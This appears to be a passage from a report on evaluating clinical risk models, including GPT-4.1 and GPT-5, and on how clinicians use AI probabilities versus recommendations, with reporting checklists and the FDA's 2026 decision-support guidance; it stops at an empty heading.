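Researchers need the same things to draw a decision curve for a language model as for ADNEX. They have to name the condition and the action, and obtain a probability of that condition for every patient. They need real patients from the setting where clinicians will use the model, because whoever writes a set of cases chooses the prevalence. They also have to fix the model version, the prompt and the form of the answer, since changing any of these can shift the probabilities.

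In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 175 patients with a brain haemorrhage at a Japanese hospital. The models received routine clinical data and selected CT images, and gave the probability that each patient would be dead or at least moderately disabled at discharge. Of the 175 patients, 79% had this outcome. The researchers compared the language models' predictions with those of a conventional risk model that they had trained on 352 earlier patients.

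All three ranked patients equally well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.85. But the language models' probabilities were too low, and GPT-5's were worse than those of the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5's Brier score was 17% worse than it would have been if every patient had received the average risk of 79%, though the confidence interval includes no difference. Net benefit shows the consequences:

| Strategy | Threshold 50% | Threshold 80% |
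|---|---|---|
| Act on everyone | 0.59 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1 with the risk model's output in the prompt | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 with the risk model's output in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.46 |

At a threshold of 50%, a hospital would do better to act on every patient than to follow GPT-5. Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in their simulations when a model underestimated risk and the threshold was below the prevalence. Reasonable thresholds are hard to identify here, because a poor prognosis does not by itself call for a particular treatment.

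Adding the conventional model's probability to the prompt brought GPT-5's stated probabilities much closer to the observed frequencies. GPT-5's Brier score was then 19% better than predicting the average risk for every patient, but the conventional model alone was 23% better. Since GPT-5 already ranked patients well, logistic recalibration on past patients would be a simpler correction to try.

On the same patients and with the same kind of prompt, the cut-off that maximised the Youden index was 68% for GPT-4.1 and 46% for GPT-5. A hospital would therefore have to choose the cut-off again whenever the supplier replaced the model.

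## How clinicians respond to probabilities and to recommendations

A hospital with a well-calibrated model still has to decide what clinicians will see. The software can show only the probability (an assistive format) or recommend an action, with or without the probability (a directive format). A probability carries more information than a bare recommendation, but only experiments can show which format leads clinicians to better decisions.

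### One hospital, one model, two formats

Researchers at the University Medical Center Utrecht made the closest comparison, trying both probabilities and recommendations with the same model. It predicts whether a patient will feel sick or vomit after surgery, so that the anaesthetist can give preventive drugs during the operation. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) report in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* that they first refitted the model to local patients. It then had a calibration slope of 1.00 but only moderate discrimination (AUROC 0.68).

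The researchers tested the assistive format in a cluster-randomised trial. They randomised the 79 anaesthetists instead of the roughly 12,000 patients, because an anaesthetist who learnt from the probabilities of some patients might have treated the others differently too. One group saw each patient's probability on screen throughout the operation, with no advice on how many drugs to give. These anaesthetists gave twice as many preventive drugs as the other group, and the increase was largest for patients at high risk. Yet 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting, compared with 43% in the other group (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.10).

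The group then added a recommendation, based largely on international guidelines, to the probability. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compares 1,483 inpatients treated before and after this change. After the change, patients at higher risk received 0.5 more drugs on average, and the odds ratio for nausea or vomiting was 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83). For a patient with a 50% risk, an odds ratio of 0.60 corresponds to a new risk of 38%, and an odds ratio of 0.97 to a new risk of 49%.

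The recommendation may not explain the whole difference, because the studies had different designs. In the trial, both groups of anaesthetists worked over the same period, so any other change in the hospital affected both. In the before-after study, any other improvement over time would look like an effect of the recommendation. Of its 42 attending anaesthetists, 34 had also taken part in the trial and knew its results, which may have led them to prescribe more. Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation probably caused the improvement, because prescribing and nausea both changed in line with the patients' risk.

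The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The trial's planners assumed that each drug would cut the risk by about a quarter. Half a drug more per patient should then lower a 50% risk to about 44%, but the observed risk was 38%. The confidence interval extends to 45%, so chance could explain the gap, but so could some other improvement in care. In the trial, by contrast, prescribing doubled but patients hardly benefited. Kappen and colleagues could not tell whether the model was too inaccurate, high-risk patients still received too few drugs, or the drugs worked less well than expected.

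Interviews and a survey of anaesthetists in the trial suggest why a probability alone was hard to use. They usually decided by intuition whether to give drugs to prevent nausea, so working with a number took extra effort during an operation. Some considered nausea less important than other problems. The model also did not compare a drug's benefits for the individual patient with its risks, such as an abnormal heart rhythm or high blood sugar. The anaesthetists said a recommendation would reduce the effort. Kappen and colleagues add that a probability alone may be enough in specialties where doctors already think in probabilities.

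### Recommendations in emergencies and complex cases

Recommendations should be particularly useful under time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians had to decide quickly whether simulated injured patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Depending on the case, they had no support, a summary of the patient's information, or the summary followed by a recommendation. They made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone brought no significant improvement, but the two kinds of support did not differ significantly either, so the experiment does not show that adding the recommendation improved decisions. Some clinicians liked having a check on their decision, while others feared that the recommendation would bias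 them.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested different kinds of advice on 228 critical care physicians. The physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, and a panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. The researchers deliberately chose complex cases, in which the AI often gave poor advice:

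| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better when shown a single recommendation than when shown options to avoid, but no format differed significantly from having no advice. Physicians shown the recommendation did much better than if they had simply obeyed it. When the advice was poor, 39% of their choices were one step away from the recommended dose, compared with 26% among unaided physicians. These neighbouring treatments were often better than the one the AI recommended.

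Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a clear recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. The direct evidence is thin, since only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder, five of whom had seen the single recommendation. Several who saw multiple options found them confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The experiment shows that physicians can adapt a directive format, but it does not show that they would do worse with a probability, because it did not include a probability-only format.

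### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how radiologists use an AI's probabilities. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without the probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the participants' answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

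The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they were no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also did better when they had been unsure themselves, but worse when they had been confident that the finding was absent. With the AI, 48% of the radiologists improved.

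To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the reported probabilities:

log-odds of final estimate = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log-odds of own estimate

A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's output (b) and their own assessment (d). The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 10%, and the AI's output is new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The correct updated probability is 50%, but with the estimated weights the radiologist arrives at about 20%.

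Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain why some readings got worse, because radiologists would still move their estimates in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore infer that radiologists also treat the AI's output as independent of their own impression, although both come from the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might notice a faint shadow, decide it is harmless and estimate a 5% probability of disease, while the AI gives 30% because of the same shadow. If 10% of patients have the disease, the AI's figure seems to multiply the odds by almost four, and with the estimated weights the radiologist would move to about 10%. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the estimate should hardly change. Radiologists in the study made this kind of mistake when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%. On average they raised their estimates,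 whereas a correct calculation would have lowered them.

The researchers had not specified the statistical model behind these weights in advance, although it fitted the data better than the alternatives they tried. They also used an old AI, CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 that analyses only the image. With a more accurate AI that also read the clinical history, radiologists would have less to add, and giving its output a quarter of the proper weight would do more harm. The system's age matters less for the double counting, since radiologists would still be looking at the same image as the AI.

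Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, which would avoid the problem of combining two opinions. Their experiment cannot show whether probabilities or yes-or-no outputs work better when a clinician has to use the AI's output, because every radiologist who had AI support saw probabilities.

### How a yes or no can be better than a probability

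Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, made that comparison outside medicine. They asked 149 loan specialists to approve or refuse real loan applications, with a bonus of ten cents for each correct decision. Each specialist worked with all five displays, ten applications at a time:

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
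| The AI's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the AI's score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70 | 67% |

Specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate when shown a yes-or-no signal with a cut-off of 50 than when shown the full probability, or about 3 points after adjusting for differences between applications. They also decided about 7% faster with the signal. Signals using the other two cut-offs were no better than having no AI.

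Less information can help because people do not combine information correctly. Suppose a specialist averages their own estimate with the AI's and approves anyone above 50%. If the specialist estimates 30% for an applicant and the AI estimates 55%, the average is 42.5% and the specialist refuses. If the display shows only "above 50", the specialist cannot tell this applicant from others with scores up to 100. If the average probability in that group is 80%, the specialist averages 30% with 80%, gets 55% and approves. Approval is the better decision because the specialists' own estimates added nothing to the AI's in this experiment.

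The same averaging can also do harm. If the specialist's estimate is 5% and the AI's is 99%, the average is 52% with the full probability but 42.5% with only "above 50", so the specialist who sees only "above 50" would wrongly refuse. A yes-or-no signal therefore helps when people undervalue moderately strong evidence more often than they need very strong evidence to change their minds. Its overall effect has to be tested for each task.

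The experiment is hard to apply to medicine because its bonus treated both kinds of error as equally bad, which made 50% the right cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best cut-off is usually close to the probability at which someone with only the AI's estimate would act. With a 10% threshold for advanced surgery, ADNEX would therefore need a cut-off of about 10%. A 50% cut-off would probably do no more good than the badly placed cut-offs in the loan experiment, and it would miss more cancers than a 10% one.

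The specialists also had no useful information that the AI lacked. The AI alone would have made 82% of decisions correctly, so any display that led people to follow it more closely would have helped. But clinicians often know something the model does not, as the benefit of clinical history in the radiology experiment shows. A yes-or-no output gives them no way to judge whether that knowledge should change the decision.

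*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a different result from an experiment in which people did add information. Members of the public judged whether statements were true, with help from a language model. When a person had to make every decision, showing the full probability worked best. A simpler display with three levels did about as well, and both were better than no AI. Participants again gave the AI too little weight, but mainly because they overestimated the reliability of their own judgement. If clinicians do the same, feedback on their own accuracy may be more useful to them than evidence of the AI's accuracy.

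### Several possible diagnoses

A clinician who has to name the disease needs more than the probability of malignancy. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) compared decision-support displays by testing them on 302 doctors and other readers, just over half of them dermatologists. The readers chose among seven diagnoses for each pigmented skin lesion, first unaided and then with one type of support.

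Readers' accuracy in diagnosing skin lesions rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's probabilities for all seven diagnoses. Accuracy did not improve when they saw a single probability of malignancy or a set of similar images with known diagnoses, although all three displays used the same neural network. The single probability's lack of effect is unsurprising, because "84% malignant" does not help a reader tell a melanoma from a basal cell carcinoma. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the display should fit the task. They suggest that a single probability might suit the decision whether to take a biopsy, but they did not test this directly.

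Readers responded to the size of the probabilities as well as the ranking. They changed their diagnosis more often when the AI gave its top choice a much higher probability than it gave theirs. A display that named only the most likely disease would not have shown them this difference. The least experienced readers gained the most from the AI. Experts gained only when they had been unsure of their diagnosis, because they were usually right when they were confident.

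Advice in prose can also take several forms. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 US radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan:

| Advice | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy |
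|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for any of the five |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% |

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to the reasoning, which lets a radiologist check each step and spot mistakes. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it gave one diagnosis and 13 when it ranked five, so some of the improvement may come from better diagnoses rather than the format. After adjustment for the radiologists' background, the step-by-step group still did better than the group without help, but not significantly better than the other two groups with GPT-4's help.

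The ranked list had no numbers, so radiologists could not tell whether the top diagnosis was much more likely than the second or only slightly more likely. This may be one reason the list helped less than the one in the skin-lesion study, although the tasks and the AI were also very different. Adding GPT-4's stated confidence might not have helped, since language models of that generation were often nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

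### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

When a display makes clinicians more likely to follow the AI, the AI's mistakes can do more harm. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion after seeing a category they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures do not predict how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

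Showing probabilities does not stop clinicians from following an AI's wrong advice. Tschandl and colleagues altered their AI's output so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability whenever the AI had been right. The typical reader's accuracy had risen by 9.5 percentage points with the genuine output but fell by 6.3 with the altered one. The altered output could mislead readers at every level of experience. Readers can use a probability to judge when the AI may be wrong only if it is lower in the cases where the AI tends to make mistakes.

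Whether clinicians benefit from following the AI depends on how often it is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), participants read X-rays and then saw a heatmap and the AI's yes-or-no decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. With those changes, the AI would improve overall accuracy if it were right in more than about 26% of cases. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold is 42%. Most products are right far more often than this, but the calculation treats all errors as equally serious.

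Other clinicians rarely change their answers in response to advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's advice. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in only 139 of them (10%). In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer in 82 of them. The net gain was 57 correct answers out of more than 5,000, or about 1%.

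More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. This protects them from its mistakes but also means they get less help from it, so the same display can be too persuasive for a trainee and not persuasive enough for a consultant. Küper and colleagues suggest helping less experienced users recognise possible AI errors and encouraging experienced users to reconsider their first answer.

### Clinicians' own estimates of probability

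Clinicians cannot use a probability well if they are poor at judging how likely things are. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) surveyed 553 primary care practitioners and found that they overestimated the probability of disease both before and after a test. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) found the same among 414 family doctors in Istanbul, whose estimates were too high in all six scenarios, three on cancers and three on infections.

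These findings can support either format. A doctor who rarely thinks in probabilities may not know what to do with "12%" and may prefer a recommendation, as the Utrecht anaesthetists did. But a bare "positive" leaves the doctor to work out the probability, which these doctors did badly. Suppose a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by five. If the true probability before the test was 5%, it is now 21%. A doctor who believed it was 20% before the test would calculate 56% and might start a treatment that a patient at 21% does not need. With a calibrated probability on the screen, the doctor does not have to do this calculation, and a recommendation next to it indicates whether 21% is high enough to act on.

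In surveys like these, doctors make estimates from memory, on paper, so the results do not show that they would misunderstand a probability calculated for the patient in front of them. In the Utrecht trial, anaesthetists who saw the probabilities gave more drugs to patients at higher risk, so they understood which patients were most likely to be sick, but they had no advice on how much to do about it.

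### Matching the format to the decision

The case for a recommendation is strongest when the decision is frequent, the action is standard, people agree on the threshold and the clinician has little information that the model lacks. Preventing nausea comes close to meeting these conditions, and so do some emergencies. But the successful Utrecht display also showed the probability, and none of the medical experiments compared a recommendation alone with the same recommendation plus a probability. The evidence for hiding the probability comes mainly from loan specialists, who had nothing to add to the AI.

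When clinicians have important information of their own, they need the model's probability so they can combine the two. The radiology experiment suggests that they also need to know what the model has already taken into account. For the 50-year-old woman with an ovarian tumour, the screen could read: "28% probability of malignancy. Advanced surgery recommended from 10%. Based on age, CA125, ultrasound features and type of centre." A surgeon who knows that several of her relatives had ovarian cancer could reasonably raise the estimate, because ADNEX does not use family history. The papillary projection would not justify raising it, because ADNEX has already taken that into account.

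When clinicians must choose among several diseases, the best-supported display is a list of the diseases with a probability for each. For free-text advice from a language model, including reasoning that the clinician can check looks promising, but the evidence comes from one experiment with an old model.

Trainees gain the most from good advice and are also the most easily misled by bad advice, so a hospital that gives them recommendations has to be especially sure that the model works on its own patients. One way to limit the risk is to ask clinicians for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which this made people less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. It would therefore be better suited to trainees who accept every recommendation than to dermatologists who already ignore nine out of ten useful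 corrections.

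## What reporting guidelines and device regulators ask for

Hospitals rarely have the data behind a risk model, so they depend on what its developers and testers publish. Researchers have written several checklists for these publications. Regulators decide separately which products need official review before sale. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its policy on software that shows clinicians a risk probability.

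### Checklists for studies of risk models

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for authors who develop or evaluate a risk model with regression or machine learning. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) describes the checklist's 27 main items as the minimum for good reporting. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives readers a way to judge such studies, with 16 questions about the quality of a model's development and 18 about the risk of bias in its evaluation, meaning the risk that the published performance is systematically wrong.

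| Topic | TRIPOD+AI (for authors) | PROBAST+AI (for readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and clinical utility | Name all measures and plots used, and why; both topics are examples | Was performance evaluated appropriately? Calibration and net benefit are examples |
| Plots | "Consider" them | No separate question |
| Threshold | Explain any classification and how the thresholds were found (development studies only) | No question |
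| Rebalanced training data | Say why and how, and describe any recalibration afterwards | Did the developers recalibrate afterwards? Did the evaluation use data without rebalancing? |
| Recalibration for new patients | Describe it and report the updated model's performance | No separate question |

Because TRIPOD+AI lists performance measures as examples, a paper that reports only an AUROC could satisfy its item on measures by giving a reason for the choice and a confidence interval. A reader using PROBAST+AI could answer "no" to the question about appropriate evaluation, but a single "no" does not automatically make the overall risk of bias high.

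Thresholds get even less attention. The TRIPOD+AI item on thresholds applies only to studies that develop a model, although hospitals that test an existing product often choose a new cut-off. PROBAST+AI assesses whether the published figures are right, not whether the cut-off makes sense. A study that chose its cut-off with the Youden index could therefore get a low risk-of-bias rating if it measured performance on other patients.

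STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy in which the test is an AI system. It adds or modifies 18 items in the STARD checklist of 2015. The 2015 checklist requires authors to define and justify each cut-off, and to say whether they fixed it in advance or explored it in the data. If a screening service chose its cut-off because it caught 18 of the 20 cancers in the study data, it would have to report that cut-off as exploratory. The main results in a STARD report are a table of test results against true diagnoses and the accuracy figures calculated from it, so the checklist suits yes-or-no outputs better than probabilities.

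TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts TRIPOD+AI for large language models. Authors who follow it report the model version, prompts, settings and form of the output and, where relevant, how they obtained probabilities and thresholds. Readers need these details because a threshold may not carry over to the next model version, as the Japanese study of brain haemorrhage showed for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

### What a checklist cannot secure

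Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model and is not a tool for judging quality. An author can satisfy the checklist item on where the threshold came from by writing that 50% was the software's default, even though a default is a poor basis for deciding whether to operate on someone.

A good PROBAST+AI rating does not show that a model is good either. Moons and colleagues point out that a sound evaluation can give trustworthy figures for a badly developed model. Those figures may show that nobody should use the model.

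A completed checklist cannot rule out that researchers tried ten cut-offs and published the best one. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing the study protocol in advance and sharing code and data where possible. This makes such selection easier to detect, but only if someone compares the protocol with the paper.

### The STRATOS advice on measures

The STRATOS guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, published in *Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025, goes further than the checklists by recommending which measures to use. It judges 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that wrong probabilities cannot be expected to score better than the correct ones. It should also have a clear focus, describing either purely statistical performance or the value of decisions, with errors weighted by their harms.

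| Type of measure | Judged | Meet both criteria | Fail at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve, partial AUROC |
| Calibration | 6 | All 6, including the slope and the expected calibration error | None |
| Overall performance | 9 | 7, including the Brier score | Discrimination slope, mean absolute error |
| Classification | 11 | None | All 11, including accuracy, F1 and sensitivity |
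| Clinical utility | 3 | Net benefit, standardised net benefit, expected cost | None |

Seventeen measures meet both criteria, and F1 is the only one that meets neither. Meeting both does not make a measure essential. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the published version, lists four essentials:

- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
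- a plot of the stated probabilities, drawn separately for patients with and without the condition

The last of these is the least familiar. In transIOTA, most women with a benign tumour had a very low predicted probability of cancer, while the probabilities for women with a malignant tumour varied more and were mostly moderate to high. A clinic can use such a plot to see how many of its patients are near the threshold and would be classified differently if the threshold moved.

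When developers test a model on patients from the same population they used to build it, Van Calster and colleagues prefer a calibration plot but accept the calibration slope alone.

### Measures in dispute

Many machine-learning researchers would object to the verdict on the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots the positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. Its supporters argue that the AUROC looks too favourable when a condition is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease and a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It finds 90 cases and raises 990 false alarms, so only 8% of the flagged patients are ill. The precision-recall curve shows this low precision, but the ROC curve does not, because it would look the same if half the patients were ill.

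Van Calster and colleagues reply that the rarity of a disease and the harm of a false alarm are separate matters. In this example, the 990 false alarms are acceptable at a threshold of 5%, where they offset 52 of the 90 cases found. At a threshold of 10% they offset 110, and the model is worse than doing nothing. The positive predictive value is 8% at both thresholds. Net benefit distinguishes the two situations, but the area under the precision-recall curve does not, because it averages over all thresholds. The reply is convincing for decisions about whole patients, but Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, where nobody can count the true negatives.

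Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (2026), call it misleading to judge models by the whole ROC curve, because clinicians use only part of the range of thresholds. They would choose models by the AUROC within a relevant range (the partial AUROC) or by average net benefit over that range. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the partial AUROC, because restricting the curve to a minimum sensitivity or specificity has no basis in decision analysis. A range of thresholds based on harms and benefits would be easier to defend, but the partial AUROC would still leave out how bad each kind of error is. A decision curve over the same range includes this, so the partial AUROC adds little.

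The two groups otherwise ask for similar things. Cabitza and colleagues also ask for calibration near the thresholds clinicians use, which is useful because errors far from the threshold rarely change a decision.

Opinion seems to be shifting on Matthews' correlation coefficient, the correlation between the yes-or-no result and the true diagnosis. Chicco and Jurman recommended it over accuracy and F1 in 2020, but Jurman and co-authors warned in the 2026 editorial that it varies with prevalence, despite its reputation for robustness. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the coefficient fell from 0.63 to 0.48 at the 10% threshold, and accuracy and F1 also got worse.

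### What studies report in practice

Published studies fall well short of the four essentials. Only about a third of the studies in the neurosurgery review mentioned earlier, and about a fifth of those in the sepsis review, reported any calibration result, so the share with a calibration plot is probably even lower.

More papers on decision curves are being published, but their number does not show what share of model studies include one. In an editorial, Cabitza and colleagues say that authors rarely report net benefit at relevant thresholds and for realistic prevalences, often calculate accuracy and similar measures at an arbitrary cut-off of 50%, and usually omit confidence intervals. This is the judgement of experienced researchers, not a count. Their view on net benefit is consistent with the TRIPOD+AI checklist, which does not require authors to draw a decision curve. Cabitza and colleagues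 want leading journals to require external validation, calibration and measures of uncertainty before they accept a paper.

### A compact report for a validation study

The essentials take up little space. The results of ADNEX in transIOTA would fit into one table, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Element | Report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To choose between advanced and conservative surgery for an ovarian tumour |
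| Patients | 894 women who had surgery, recruited 2015–2019; 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour |
| Threshold | 10%, from an international consensus statement; it accepts up to nine unnecessary operations per necessary one. Clinicians' range: 5–40% |
| Discrimination | AUROC 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) |
| Calibration | The plot shows stated risks that are too low almost throughout. Observed-to-expected ratio 1.23 (1.17 to 1.29), slope 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) |
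| Clinical utility | Net benefit at 10%: 0.443, against 0.428 for surgery for everyone (difference 0.004 to 0.025). The decision curve is above both defaults from 5% to 40% |
| Stated probabilities | Mostly very low for benign tumours; widely spread, mostly moderate to high, for malignant ones |
| Results at 10% | 414 true and 164 false positives, 296 true and 20 false negatives. Positive predictive value 72% (68% to 75%), negative 94% (91% to 96%) |
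| Recalibration | Logistic recalibration corrected most of the error, but needs testing on other women |
| Limits | The results do not cover women under follow-up without surgery |

The plots would go next to the table. A full paper also has to describe missing data, justify the sample size and report results in important subgroups. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to include at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, as well as newer formulas for calculating the number each study needs. The transIOTA study easily exceeds the earlier minimum.

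TRIPOD+AI calls for confidence intervals around performance estimates, but Van Calster and colleagues make an exception for measures of clinical utility. Reporting the interval for the difference from the better default, as in the table, should satisfy both guidelines.

A surgeon could conclude from this table that ADNEX is useful at the 10% threshold even without recalibration, but that its probabilities are too low to quote to patients like these. An AUROC of 0.91 alone would not have been enough to reach either conclusion.

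### The US exemption for decision support

Journals can ask for such a report, but a company does not need to publish in a journal to sell software. In the United States, the main question is whether the software counts as a medical device. If it does, the FDA may have to review it before sale. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

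1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

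In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA read the third criterion narrowly, allowing a list of treatment options but not a single specific recommendation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) recounts that the FDA put a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease in the same category as a single recommendation. The FDA therefore treated an assistive format as a directive one. Software could stay outside the device rules if it listed "conservative surgery, advanced surgery, further tests", but not if it showed the surgeon a 28% risk. Software for time-critical decisions also failed this criterion, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022).

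### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued a new version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly later one on 29 January. The statement about risk probabilities and scores is gone. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) still says that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, which means that it will not enforce the device rules. Its examples come in pairs:

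| Enforcement discretion | Still regulated |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
| A recommended care pathway for chronic low back pain | A pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
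| A diagnosis based on a radiologist's written findings | The same, if the software also analyses the image |

The software in the left-hand column is not legally exempt. Faruq and Deoras's FDA webinar slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), describe it as meeting every criterion except the third. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can therefore withdraw its discretion without a change in the law.

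The phrase "only one option is clinically appropriate" fits a recommendation better than a probability. According to the National Law Review, the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. For our patient with a risk of 28%, clinicians' thresholds of 5% to 40% would support either kind of surgery, so "advanced surgery" is not the only appropriate option. The probability is a single output, and the cardiovascular and transplant examples suggest that the FDA would accept it on those grounds. A developer who adds a recommendation to the probability, as the Utrecht researchers did, may therefore have more to justify than one who shows only the probability.

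Whether software is a device also depends on the source of its inputs. An ADNEX calculator that uses measurements typed in by a doctor works with medical information that the FDA accepts. If an ultrasound machine's software measured the lesion and then applied ADNEX, it would be analysing an image and would therefore be a device.

### Software that remains regulated

Most of the diagnostic products described earlier remain devices because they analyse mammograms, chest X-rays or photographs of the retina. Sepsis and stroke alerts also remain regulated, even when they use only data from the patient's record. Software that looks for possible heart attacks using electrocardiogram reports and blood results remains regulated as well, and that description closely fits CoDE-ACS. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is also a device, although under other policies the FDA may not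 enforce device requirements for some of it.

The FDA is concerned about urgent decisions because of automation bias. Faruq and Deoras write that this bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA expects the bias to be stronger when clinicians are in a hurry, because they have less time to consider other information. The 2022 guidance discussed this under the third criterion, but it now comes under the fourth, where the question is whether the professional has enough time to check the basis for the advice.

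The experiments described earlier support only part of this reasoning. Wrong advice misled radiologists, but those experiments did not test whether time pressure makes this worse. Decision support that included a recommendation helped the clinicians who had to decide quickly about simulated injured patients. In urgent decisions, advice may be both most helpful and hardest to check. That is a reasonable argument for testing such software before it is sold, and regulating it does not prevent its use.

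The FDA accepts a prediction of future cardiovascular events but not one for the next 24 hours, and the boundary between the two is hard to locate. Gonzalez and Newberger ask what time frame is long enough. The FDA also still regulates a tool that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure, because it says the tool supports time-critical decisions.

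### Arguments over the change

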